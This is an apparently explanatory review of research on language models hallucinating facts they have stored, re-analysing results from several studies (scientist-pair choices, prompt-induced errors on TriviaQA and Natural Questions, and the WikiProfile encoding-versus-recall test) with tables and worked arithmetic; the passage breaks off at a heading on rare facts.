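Hu and colleagues started with profiles of 9,090 scientists and kept the most similar 0.01% of all possible pairs. They used Google's Gemini to write the questions and OpenAI's GPT to help remove invalid ones. They tested four model families with little or no thinking and again with more. "Claude-low" is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low thinking setting, not a smaller model. For DeepSeek, the two settings are the chat and reasoning versions of V3.2.

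| Model and setting | Errors | Overall error rate | Passes both probes | Known-fact error rate | Known-fact share | Errors with both probes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 699 | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 182 | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1,089 | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 309 | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
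| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 73 | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 92 | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 344 | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 300 | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

The Claude-low figures agree with the formula that connects the two rates:

known-fact share = 0.7634 × 0.1899 / 0.2390 = 60.7%

The model passed both probes on 2,233 questions but chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them. Those 424 are 60.7% of its 699 errors.

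Gemini has the highest known-fact shares, despite some of the lowest known-fact error rates, because it passes both probes on about 97% of the questions. Gemini also helped write the questions, which makes comparisons with the other families less reliable.

More thinking helped Claude most on facts it knew. Its known-fact errors fell from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell from 275 to 116. DeepSeek showed a similar but smaller difference. The gain was modest for GPT-5.2, and Gemini made slightly more errors with more thinking. The sets of known facts differ between settings, because a fact counted as known only if the model passed the probes at that setting.

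The last column, which never exceeds 5.5%, covers only errors where the model got both probes wrong, so it doesn't measure the full share of errors due to ignorance. The probes in a pair always have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has said "yes" to both or "no" to both, which doesn't distinguish the two scientists. Another 38% of Claude-low's errors are of this kind. If every failed pair of probes counts as ignorance, 39% of Claude-low's errors are on facts it doesn't know.

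A model can easily pass a yes-or-no probe by luck, so using only one probe per fact can inflate the share of errors that appear to be on known facts. Claude-low got exactly one probe right on 667 questions and chose the wrong scientist on 266 of those. If it knew one fact in every such pair and guessed the other at even odds, about 667 more pairs would have passed by luck. With the same error rate, those pairs would account for about 266 of the 424 apparent known-fact errors, and the share of errors on known facts would fall from 61% to 23%. The same correction lowers Gemini's share at its high setting from 80% to 61%. The assumption is too harsh for some settings. For Claude at high thinking, it implies 107 lucky cases among 66 errors, which is impossible.

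The two-way choice also inflates the known-fact share, because a model that lacks the facts will still pick the right scientist about half the time. Claude-low failed at least one probe on 692 questions but chose wrongly on only 275 of them. If the questions had been open-ended and it had got 90% of the 692 wrong, it would have made about 623 ignorance errors. With its 424 known-fact errors unchanged, the known-fact share would have been about 40%.

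### Stating a fact and combining facts

In Kim and colleagues' test, a successful rewording gets the model to correctly answer the question it first got wrong, whereas the scientist test compares answers to two different questions. A model that wrongly chooses Einstein may still answer, when asked directly, that he won the Nobel Prize. To choose correctly, it has to identify the prize as the deciding fact, recall who won it and rule out the winner. An error could come from any of these steps, and only a failure to recall the prize resembles a failure to state a known fact.

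Hu and colleagues ran a second version of the test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall their awards, jobs or education. Claude-low's errors fell from 699 to five and DeepSeek chat's from 1,089 to 99. There were no errors in six of the eight settings. The models can evidently compare two people when given the facts, which suggests that many of the original errors arose because the model did not recall the relevant fact while reading a description that fitted both candidates.

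If so, these errors are closer to recall failures than to faulty logic. But the profiles also supplied facts that the models lacked, and made the decisive one easy to find. A cleaner test would be to give a model only its own two probe answers. Any errors that remained would come from the comparison, while any that disappeared would show that the model could compare the facts but was not recalling them unprompted.

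Hu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often associations appear in the training text. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one depend mainly on

(frequency of the misleading association / frequency of the correct association) × (strength of the wrong answer given its association / strength of the right answer given its association)

If the training text links Einstein to famous physics far more often than it links the other candidate, that association can outweigh the detail that rules Einstein out. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains a decisive detail. Hu and colleagues also could not measure the frequencies, because the models' training data is not public.

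The researchers tested whether the models simply favour famous people, measuring fame by the length, page views and external links of each candidate's Wikipedia article. In all eight settings, the models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. Claude-low, for example, erred on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. The researchers conclude that any misleading associations must be more specific, such as between a person and a university or an award. That would fit the data, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

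Their other test, a set of 500 everyday choices, is further from factual recall. A related example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that you should walk, although the car has to be there. Claude got 16% of the everyday choices wrong, GPT 9%, Gemini 4% and DeepSeek chat 36%. Each choice can be settled using the prompt or common sense, so these are errors of reasoning or attention, and their rates don't measure how often models misstate facts they know.

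The 61% for Claude-low and the 63% from Kim and colleagues are similar only by coincidence. The 61% is the share of wrong choices between near-identical scientists for which the model passed two yes-or-no questions. The 63% is the share of wrong short answers, in a specially assembled set, that at least one variant corrected. Averaging the two figures would not give a better estimate of either.

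## Changing the prompt on questions the model gets right

Simhi and colleagues started with questions that a model reliably answered correctly, rather than with its mistakes. They put different text in front of these questions and counted how many the model then got wrong, which gives an error rate for facts the model knows.

### Selecting the known facts

The experiments used three open base models from 2024, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine. Removing questions with long answers left about 24,000 from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions.

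Simhi and colleagues gave the model three easy worked examples, such as the capital of France, and then generated one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They left out the remaining questions, which made up only about 5% of the total.

The middle group is small partly because the test collects so few answers. With 170 answers per question, 42% of PaLM 2-S's questions fell in that group.

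Simhi and colleagues ran eight versions of the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions to check how much its details matter. They varied the worked examples, the temperature, the number of samples and the length of the answers. On average, two versions gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one version had no worked examples. The labels are therefore stable as long as the prompt includes worked examples, which people rarely provide when they ask ordinary questions.

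Next, the researchers gave each known question again with one of four kinds of text in front of it, and took a single greedy answer:

| Setting | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction such as "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact", and one worked example |
| Persona | A request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother, and one worked example |
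| Alice-Bob | A story with spelling mistakes about Bob, the weaker of two students, who needs only two right answers out of four to pass a test, and one worked example |
| Snowballing | Three worked examples with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France |

With a truthful prompt, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a pentagon instead of a pentahedron. Some snowballing errors are much stranger. Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of a united Germany in 1990, and Mistral said the stars on the United States flag are red.

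The known-fact error rates were as follows:

| Model and question set | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
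| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

In the published range of 4% to 24%, the low end is Gemma's rate on TriviaQA with an instruction to be truthful, and the high end is its rate on Natural Questions after three false answers. The first three settings give similar rates, with 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 8% to 14% on Natural Questions.

### From error rates to shares

Simhi and colleagues don't report known-fact shares, but their counts allow an estimate. With the truthful prompt, Gemma got 639 of its 16,097 known TriviaQA facts wrong. It also had 6,991 unknown facts. If it got all of those wrong too, the known-fact share is

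639 / (639 + 6,991) = 8.4%

The same arithmetic for every model gives these shares:

| Model and question set | Known-fact errors, truthful | Unknown facts | Share, truthful | Share, snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 639 | 6,991 | 8.4% | 26.8% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 842 | 7,356 | 10.3% | 18.5% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 765 | 7,650 | 9.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 651 | 13,762 | 4.5% | 11.9% |
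| Llama, Natural Questions | 835 | 14,739 | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 687 | 14,689 | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The persona and Alice-Bob prompts give shares of 5% to 12%.

Assuming the model gets every unknown question wrong has little effect. If Gemma got 3% of its unknown TriviaQA questions right under the truthful prompt, its share would rise only from 8.4% to 8.6%.

Leaving out the middle group matters more. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used the same sorting and also gave the counts for this group, which makes up 3% to 5% of the questions. If the models knew all of these facts and got every one wrong under the truthful prompt, the shares would be 17% to 18% on TriviaQA and 11% to 12% on Natural Questions, roughly twice as high as when the group is left out. The true figures under this test should lie between the two sets of numbers.

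All three models have a higher known-fact error rate on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, but a lower known-fact share. With the truthful prompt, Gemma made almost the same number of known-fact errors on both, 651 on Natural Questions and 639 on TriviaQA. It knew only about half as many of the answers in Natural Questions, so its known-fact error rate was higher there. It also had about twice as many unknown facts there, so known-fact errors were a smaller share of all its errors. The higher rate on Natural Questions therefore doesn't mean that a larger share of the errors there comes from failing to use knowledge.

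### Checks on the sorting

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the labels predict which errors a prompt can correct. They took 500 random errors of each kind for every model, question set and setting, and added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts and about 1% to 3% of the others.

They also tried a second wording and concluded that the phrasing isn't crucial. The gap between the two groups did remain, but its size depended on the wording. Mistral's correction rate for known-fact errors on Natural Questions after snowballing was 51% with the first wording and 16% with the second.

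In the truthful setting, the prompt that produced the errors already contained nearly the same instruction, yet adding another one corrected 17% to 34% of the known-fact errors. The right and wrong answers likely had similar probabilities, so almost any change to the text could reverse their order. The instruction's meaning is a less likely explanation, since it would have to account for both the errors and their correction.

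In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues ran a different check, called steering, which changes the model's internal activations instead of its prompt. They averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for hallucinations (H), and moved the activations for a new question (E) in the direction of the difference:

new E = E + α × (F − H)

Here α sets the strength of the change. Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should work only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of known-fact errors and 5% to 7% of ignorance errors. The gap was sometimes narrow on Natural Questions, where steering corrected 7% of known-fact errors and 5% of ignorance errors for Gemma with the Alice-Bob prompt.

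Even a low correction rate among ignorance errors can matter, because there are so many of them. Steering corrected 6% of Gemma's ignorance errors on TriviaQA in the truthful setting. If the model had stored all the facts behind those corrections, about 420 of its 6,991 ignorance errors would be known-fact errors, and the known-fact share would rise from 8.4% to about 14%. Some of the corrections may have been lucky, so this is an upper estimate of this effect. Still, a check that separates the two groups well on average can leave the share uncertain.

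Grading mistakes can instead inflate the share, because these studies also rely on exact matching, which can count a right answer as a hallucination. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 apparent hallucinations by hand and found one answer that was essentially right. This suggests that such mistakes are rare when base models give short answers, though 40 cases are too few to measure the rate precisely.

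### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use models further trained to follow instructions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. They kept the six-answer test and the Alice-Bob prompt, and added a "child" prompt, free of spelling mistakes and false statements, in which a pupil asks for help with a big school project.

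Exact matching worked less well for the instruction-tuned models, which sometimes gave synonyms or no answer. The researchers removed every apparent hallucination that might be a grading mistake, such as one that shared more than half its words with the reference. This filter removed 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations. The researchers call it very harsh, so it probably removed some real errors too.

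The remaining counts for the child prompt give these known-fact error rates:

| Model | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.9% |

The instruction-tuned version has the higher rate in every pair, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. The same is true with the Alice-Bob prompt, where Llama's instruction-tuned version reaches almost 20% on Natural Questions.

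This is a reason not to treat the rates for base models as an upper limit for the models people use. It doesn't prove that instruction tuning makes models worse at using what they know, because each version had its own set of known facts and the prompt format also differed, with the worked examples laid out as a conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives no counts of unknown facts, so these rates can't be converted into the share of hallucinations that occur on known facts.

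### Errors made with high certainty

If a model were always unsure when it misstated a fact it knew, a user could catch the errors by checking its confidence. Simhi and colleagues tested this with three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely token
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are (a low value means high certainty)

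To divide certain from uncertain answers, they chose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers before doing this. With the natural mix, where wrong answers are rare, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as certain.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that 10% to 40% of known-fact errors were above the threshold. The averages in *HACK* range from 9% to 43%, depending on the model, question set and measure. Both ranges are percentages of known-fact errors, not of all errors or all known facts. With the child prompt on TriviaQA, for example, base Mistral got 3.5% of its known facts wrong, and about 20% of those errors were above the threshold by the first measure. So it made a high-certainty error on about 0.7% of the facts it knew.

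The threshold for counting an answer as "certain" varies widely between models. Base Mistral's threshold for the first measure was a probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of its errors were above that. For the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A probability of 0.9 is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer from the instruction-tuned model than from the base model. Errors from a larger base model, Gemma-2-27B, had about the same certainty as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

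High-certainty errors were also more consistent. The researchers measured the overlap between the errors under two prompts with the Jaccard similarity:

J = number of errors in both sets / number of errors in at least one set

The Jaccard similarity (J) between the high-certainty errors under the child prompt and those under the Alice-Bob prompt was between 7% and 36%. For random selections of the same number of errors, it was between 2% and 13%. Simhi and colleagues conclude that high-certainty errors are a distinct group and not noise.

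Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives one example for each of its six models, and at least two of these answers are defensible. When asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", the standard term in ecology, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 series, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Other answers are plainly wrong. For example, Mistral's instruction-tuned version named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of one of her own books, with a probability of 0.99.

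Six examples can't show how common this problem is. But questions with two acceptable answers are likely to be overrepresented among high-certainty errors, since a model is more likely to be certain of an answer that is correct. These supposed errors would also recur from prompt to prompt, so consistency doesn't rule the problem out.

### Which facts fail

Two models that know the same fact often don't get it wrong under the same prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues looked only at facts that both models in a pair knew, and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.09 to 0.16 between their errors. If two models make the same number of errors, the fraction that each shares with the other is

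2J / (1 + J)

A similarity of 0.09 to 0.16 therefore means that 17% to 28% of each model's errors also appear in the other's. This is more than chance would produce. If both models got 5% of their shared known facts wrong and their errors were independent, only about 5% of one model's errors would appear in the other's. Some facts seem more prone to errors than others across models, but most errors are specific to one model, so Llama's errors on known facts would be a poor guide to Gemma's.

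Changing the prompt also changes which facts a single model gets wrong. In *HACK*, the similarity between the same model's errors under two prompt settings ranged from 0.29 to 0.47, so roughly half of the errors under one prompt recur under the other. If a model fails on 5% of its known facts under each of two prompts, it fails on about 7% to 8% under at least one of them. More prompts would raise the total further. Researchers who report a known-fact error rate therefore need to state whether it counts failures under one prompt or under any of several, just as those who study rewordings need to state how many they tried.

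### Do the prompts manufacture the errors?

The researchers looked for prompts that make models fail. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call this a main limitation of their work, because hallucinations in ordinary use may have other triggers and properties.

The objection is strongest for snowballing. After three questions with false answers, another false answer is a reasonable continuation for a base model. When Mistral answers that the stars on the flag are red, it may be able to recall their colour easily and just be continuing the pattern. Snowballing measures how easily false context overrides knowledge, and its rates of 11% to 24% aren't estimates of how often a model misstates known facts when asked an ordinary question. It is still relevant to real use, because false statements occur in real conversations and a model can build on its own earlier mistake in a long answer. The Alice-Bob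 story has a similar flaw, since it suggests that the student answering isn't very good, though its results are close to those of the milder prompts.

Simhi and colleagues reply that the mild prompts cause errors too. The truthful prompts contain a request for accuracy and no false information, but the models still got 4% to 12% of known facts wrong. For *HACK*, they replaced snowballing with a "realistic" setting that included ordinary requests for help, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", and instructions to a knowledgeable assistant. With ten of these prompts, the models got 4% to 5% of known facts wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 11% on Natural Questions, almost the same as with the truthful prompts.

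Their evidence that these prompts are realistic is fairly thin. They found similar phrases in collections of real chatbot conversations, but several of their examples are requests for help with maths, not factual questions. They also asked four graduate students to rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The realistic prompts averaged 2.6, compared with 3.6 for prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and 2.3 for prompts that assign the model an ordinary role. The rated prompts included the Alice-Bob story, so the 2.6 average doesn't cover only the plain requests. The ratings suggest that the realistic prompts were less leading than deliberate attacks, but they don't show that the prompts were neutral.

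The mild settings also change the number of worked examples. The knowledge test has three, whereas the truthful, persona, Alice-Bob and realistic prompts have one. Some of the errors may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than from the added text. A control with one worked example and no added text would separate the two effects, but the settings don't include one.

These results don't show that asking for truthful answers makes a model less accurate. The model's greedy answer to every known fact was correct under the original prompt, so the error rate on this group starts at zero and a new prompt can only raise it. The rate includes answers that the new prompt makes wrong but leaves out answers that it corrects. If the truthful prompt made 639 of Gemma's correct answers wrong and corrected 639 others, Gemma's overall accuracy would stay the same, but its error rate on known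 facts would still be 4%.

That weakens the objection that the prompts create errors, since they may partly be moving errors from one question to another. A prompt containing three quiz questions with answers is no more natural than one that asks for accuracy. If the researchers had selected known facts with the truthful prompt and then switched to the three worked examples, they would probably have found some errors then too. Kim and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, since rewording a plain question that had been answered incorrectly sometimes produced a correct answer in their test.

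The mild-prompt results are therefore good evidence that small models misstate some facts they know even when the prompt doesn't mislead them, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in normal use. The most natural prompt, a bare question with no worked examples, also changed the knowledge labels most, on about a fifth of the questions. Some of that change may occur because a bare question doesn't show a base model what form the answer should take. Simhi and colleagues suggest that future work test instruction-tuned models on questions from real users, which would avoid much of that problem.

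## Testing whether missed facts are stored in the model

Most of the tests so far count a fact as unknown if the model gets the question wrong every time, however it is worded. Calderon and colleagues tested whether the model has still stored the fact. They gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and checked whether the model could supply the rest. Then they asked plain questions without the text.

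A fact is encoded if the model can supply it from such text. A recall failure is an encoded fact that the model doesn't reliably give when asked directly. Here, a fact counts as known if it is encoded, so the known-fact share is the fraction of missed facts that are encoded.

### One fact in ten tasks

The test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each. One fact, from the article on the Glasgow band Love and Money, is that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed the group with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

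| Task | What the model gets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, up to the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The same opening, then a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only the question of which bassist formed Love and Money with the three from Friends Again | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only the question of which band Bobby Paterson formed with the three from Friends Again | Love and Money |
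| Multiple choice, in four versions | One of the four plain questions, with four options | As above |

The completion and contextual tasks measure encoding. The completion task resembles how the model was originally trained, which was to continue text. But chat models sometimes continue a sentence reasonably without giving the missing fact, so the contextual task asks for it directly. The four plain questions measure recall, and the multiple-choice versions measure whether the model recognises the answer.

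Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro built most of the test. It picked out candidate facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, rejected those that were easy to guess or likely to change, and wrote the questions. It also used web search to find questions with more than one right answer. Calderon and colleagues then checked by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three faulty facts in a further sample of 50 that three of the four models had missed, so bad questions probably explain only a small part of the failures.

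The researchers took facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles because models were likely to have stored them, so even small models would have some to test. The results therefore describe only facts of that kind, and don't show how much of what people ask about is stored in a model.

### The rules and the five profiles

The model answers each task eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade is

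g = c / (c + i)

The grade leaves out refusals and partly correct answers, so a model with three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly correct and two refusals gets 0.75. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5. A false answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges, so "incorrect" is slightly broader than the definition of hallucination used here.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with context, with thinking switched off. It counts as recalled if the model passes all four plain questions. Calderon and colleagues call such a fact "known", but "recalled" avoids confusion with the knowledge criterion. They test recall both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

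| Profile | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, made an educated guess, or stored the fact in a form that the encoding tasks didn't detect. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were recalled without thinking but not encoded, and the researchers left these out.

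A fact can count as a recall failure because of a single failed question. Suppose a model completes the article correctly and names Bobby Paterson in answer to both direct questions, but usually gives the wrong band for one of the reverse questions. If thinking doesn't help, the fact about Love and Money counts as a recall failure.

### Results for 13 models

The researchers tested 13 models and graded about 4.5 million answers. The newest were GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, from late 2025. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary of the work covered the same 13 models.

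The first five columns of figures below are percentages of all facts. The last two give the known-fact share, calculated from the profiles.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Share, no thinking | Share, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 90% | 82% |
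| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 84% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 73% | 65% |
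| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 63% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 53% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 36% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 14% | 13% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models have encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. With thinking, these rates fall to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5. The total missed without thinking, including facts the models haven't encoded, is 28% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38% for GPT-5.

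For GPT-5.2 with thinking, the known-fact share is

17.6 / (17.6 + 6.8) = 72%

The 72% is a share of missed facts, not of wrong answers. The model will usually answer all four questions wrong when it hasn't encoded a fact, but may answer only one wrong when it fails to recall a fact it has encoded. The share of wrong answers that concern encoded facts is therefore probably lower than 72%.

The thinking figures also slightly overstate recall, because a fact counts as recalled if the model passes either with or without thinking. Models fail on some facts with thinking that they recall without it, so a model that always thinks would recall slightly fewer.

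### Size and family

In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at using what it stores. Dividing by the number of encoded facts leads to a different conclusion:

| Gemma 3 model | Encoded facts not directly recalled | Known-fact share, no thinking |
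|---|---|---|
| 1B | 94% | 14% |
| 4B | 76% | 36% |
| 12B | 63% | 53% |
| 27B | 53% | 63% |

The known-fact error rate falls at every step, so the larger models are better at recalling what they have encoded. The known-fact share still rises because encoding failures fall faster. A larger model also has many more encoded facts that it could fail to recall, so the number of recall failures goes up.

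Models that encode similar numbers of facts can differ a lot in recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 both encode about 92% of the facts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash directly recalls 45% and GPT-5.2 recalls 57%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encodes and recalls fewer facts. GPT-4.1 directly recalls slightly more than GPT-5, though GPT-5 gains about twice as much from thinking.

The Gemini models may have an advantage because a Gemini model wrote and graded the test. The grading is unlikely to have helped them much, since GPT-5 graded 4,160 of the same answers and agreed with the Gemini grader on 98.2% of them. But this comparison doesn't test whether Gemini tended to choose facts that Gemini models know when writing the test.

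### Reverse questions

Many recall failures come from the direction of the question. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones.

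When the larger models miss a fact, they fail only on the reverse questions 40% to 50% of the time and in both directions another 15% to 30% of the time. Small models most often fail in both directions.

It's debatable whether a reverse-only failure is an error on a known fact. The answer to both encoding tasks is Bobby Paterson, so passing them doesn't show that a model can name the band when given the bassist. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer from this that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble producing the answer.

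The multiple-choice results show that the models have usable information about these facts. But once the options include Love and Money, a model can start from the band's name and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which only requires recalling the fact in the direction it was learned. The model can also rule out wrong options such as Friends Again, which the reverse question itself names as a different band.

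*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks. A model might then have what it needs to complete a sentence with a fact but lack part of what it needs to answer a question about it, in which case the failure to answer would be partly a storage failure.

### Does the scoring rule create the gap?

A model has to pass only one of two tasks for encoding but all four for recall. The blog post *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026) points out that a loose test of storage and a strict test of recall will produce a gap whatever the model is like. If a model passes every task with probability p, and the results are independent,

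encoded = 1 − (1 − p)²

recalled = p⁴

At p = 0.9, 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as recalled, even though the model does equally well on every task.

The same formulas can be run backwards. The table takes each model's direct recall, finds the p that would produce it, and calculates how many facts would then count as encoded:

| Model | Direct recall | Implied p | Encoded if tasks were independent | Encoded as measured |
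|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.92 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.89 | 99% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0.78 | 95% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10% | 0.57 | 81% | 43% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the scoring rule alone could account for nearly the whole gap. If task results were independent, the Gemma models would have far more encoded facts than the researchers found, so the results can't be independent for those models. The results should be correlated, because a model that has never learned a fact will tend to fail all six tasks, and the two encoding tasks share the same text. Taking a majority of eight answers also removes much of the luck in each result. The scoring rule accounts for less of the gap when the results are more strongly correlated.

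GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 26%. It failed in at least one direction for 35%, so it failed in both for about 8%. That is more than the 4% expected if the failures were independent, but the overlap is still small, so requiring success in both directions adds many failures.

Counting only the direct questions removes this effect. GPT-5 then fails on 17% of its encoded facts, or 16% of all facts, instead of 34%. It hasn't encoded about 5%. Even if it missed every one of those, the known-fact share would be

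16.3 / (16.3 + 4.8) = 77%

A single direct question is easier still than a pair. If the two wordings are equally hard, GPT-5 must fail each one on at least half of the 17%, so encoded facts make up at least 63% of those it misses on one question. The strict rule therefore roughly doubles GPT-5's recall failures, but most of the facts it misses would be encoded with or without it.

Calderon and colleagues also tried pass marks other than 0.5. Even at 0.99, where every gradable answer must be right, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger part of the total. This shows that the encoding results don't depend on a few lucky samples. Raising the pass mark doesn't settle the objection to the scoring rule, because the "either of two" and "all of four" rules stay the same.

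Their tests of wording have a similar limitation. In 104 comparisons, they found no significant difference in overall success between questions that stayed close to the article and more conversational ones. But a model could miss different facts under each wording and still have the same total. Kim and colleagues found that many individual answers changed with the wording.

### Whether the context gives the answer away

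All of these shares depend on the assumption that a model has stored the fact if it completes the article. The opening of the Love and Money article gives the band's city, its style of music, the year it formed and the names of the other three members. The direct question leaves most of this out. The extra details might help a model recall Bobby Paterson, but they might also help it guess.

A particular bassist's name is hard to guess, and the selection process removed many easier cases. For example, the researchers' instructions rule out "South Africa" as the missing end of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, got the same text as the others and passed an encoding task for only 14% of facts, so the text alone rarely reveals the answer.

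However, a stronger model can guess better because it knows more about the people and places in the text. If it has stored that Bobby Paterson played with other Glasgow musicians, it might name him without having stored who founded this band. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving models similar passages about events after their training, as Ye and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.

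If GPT-5 had guessed from context a tenth of the facts it appeared to know but failed to recall without thinking, the share of missed facts that it knows would fall from 88% to 79%. That share would fall below half only if it had guessed more than 40% of those apparently known facts.

### Rare facts

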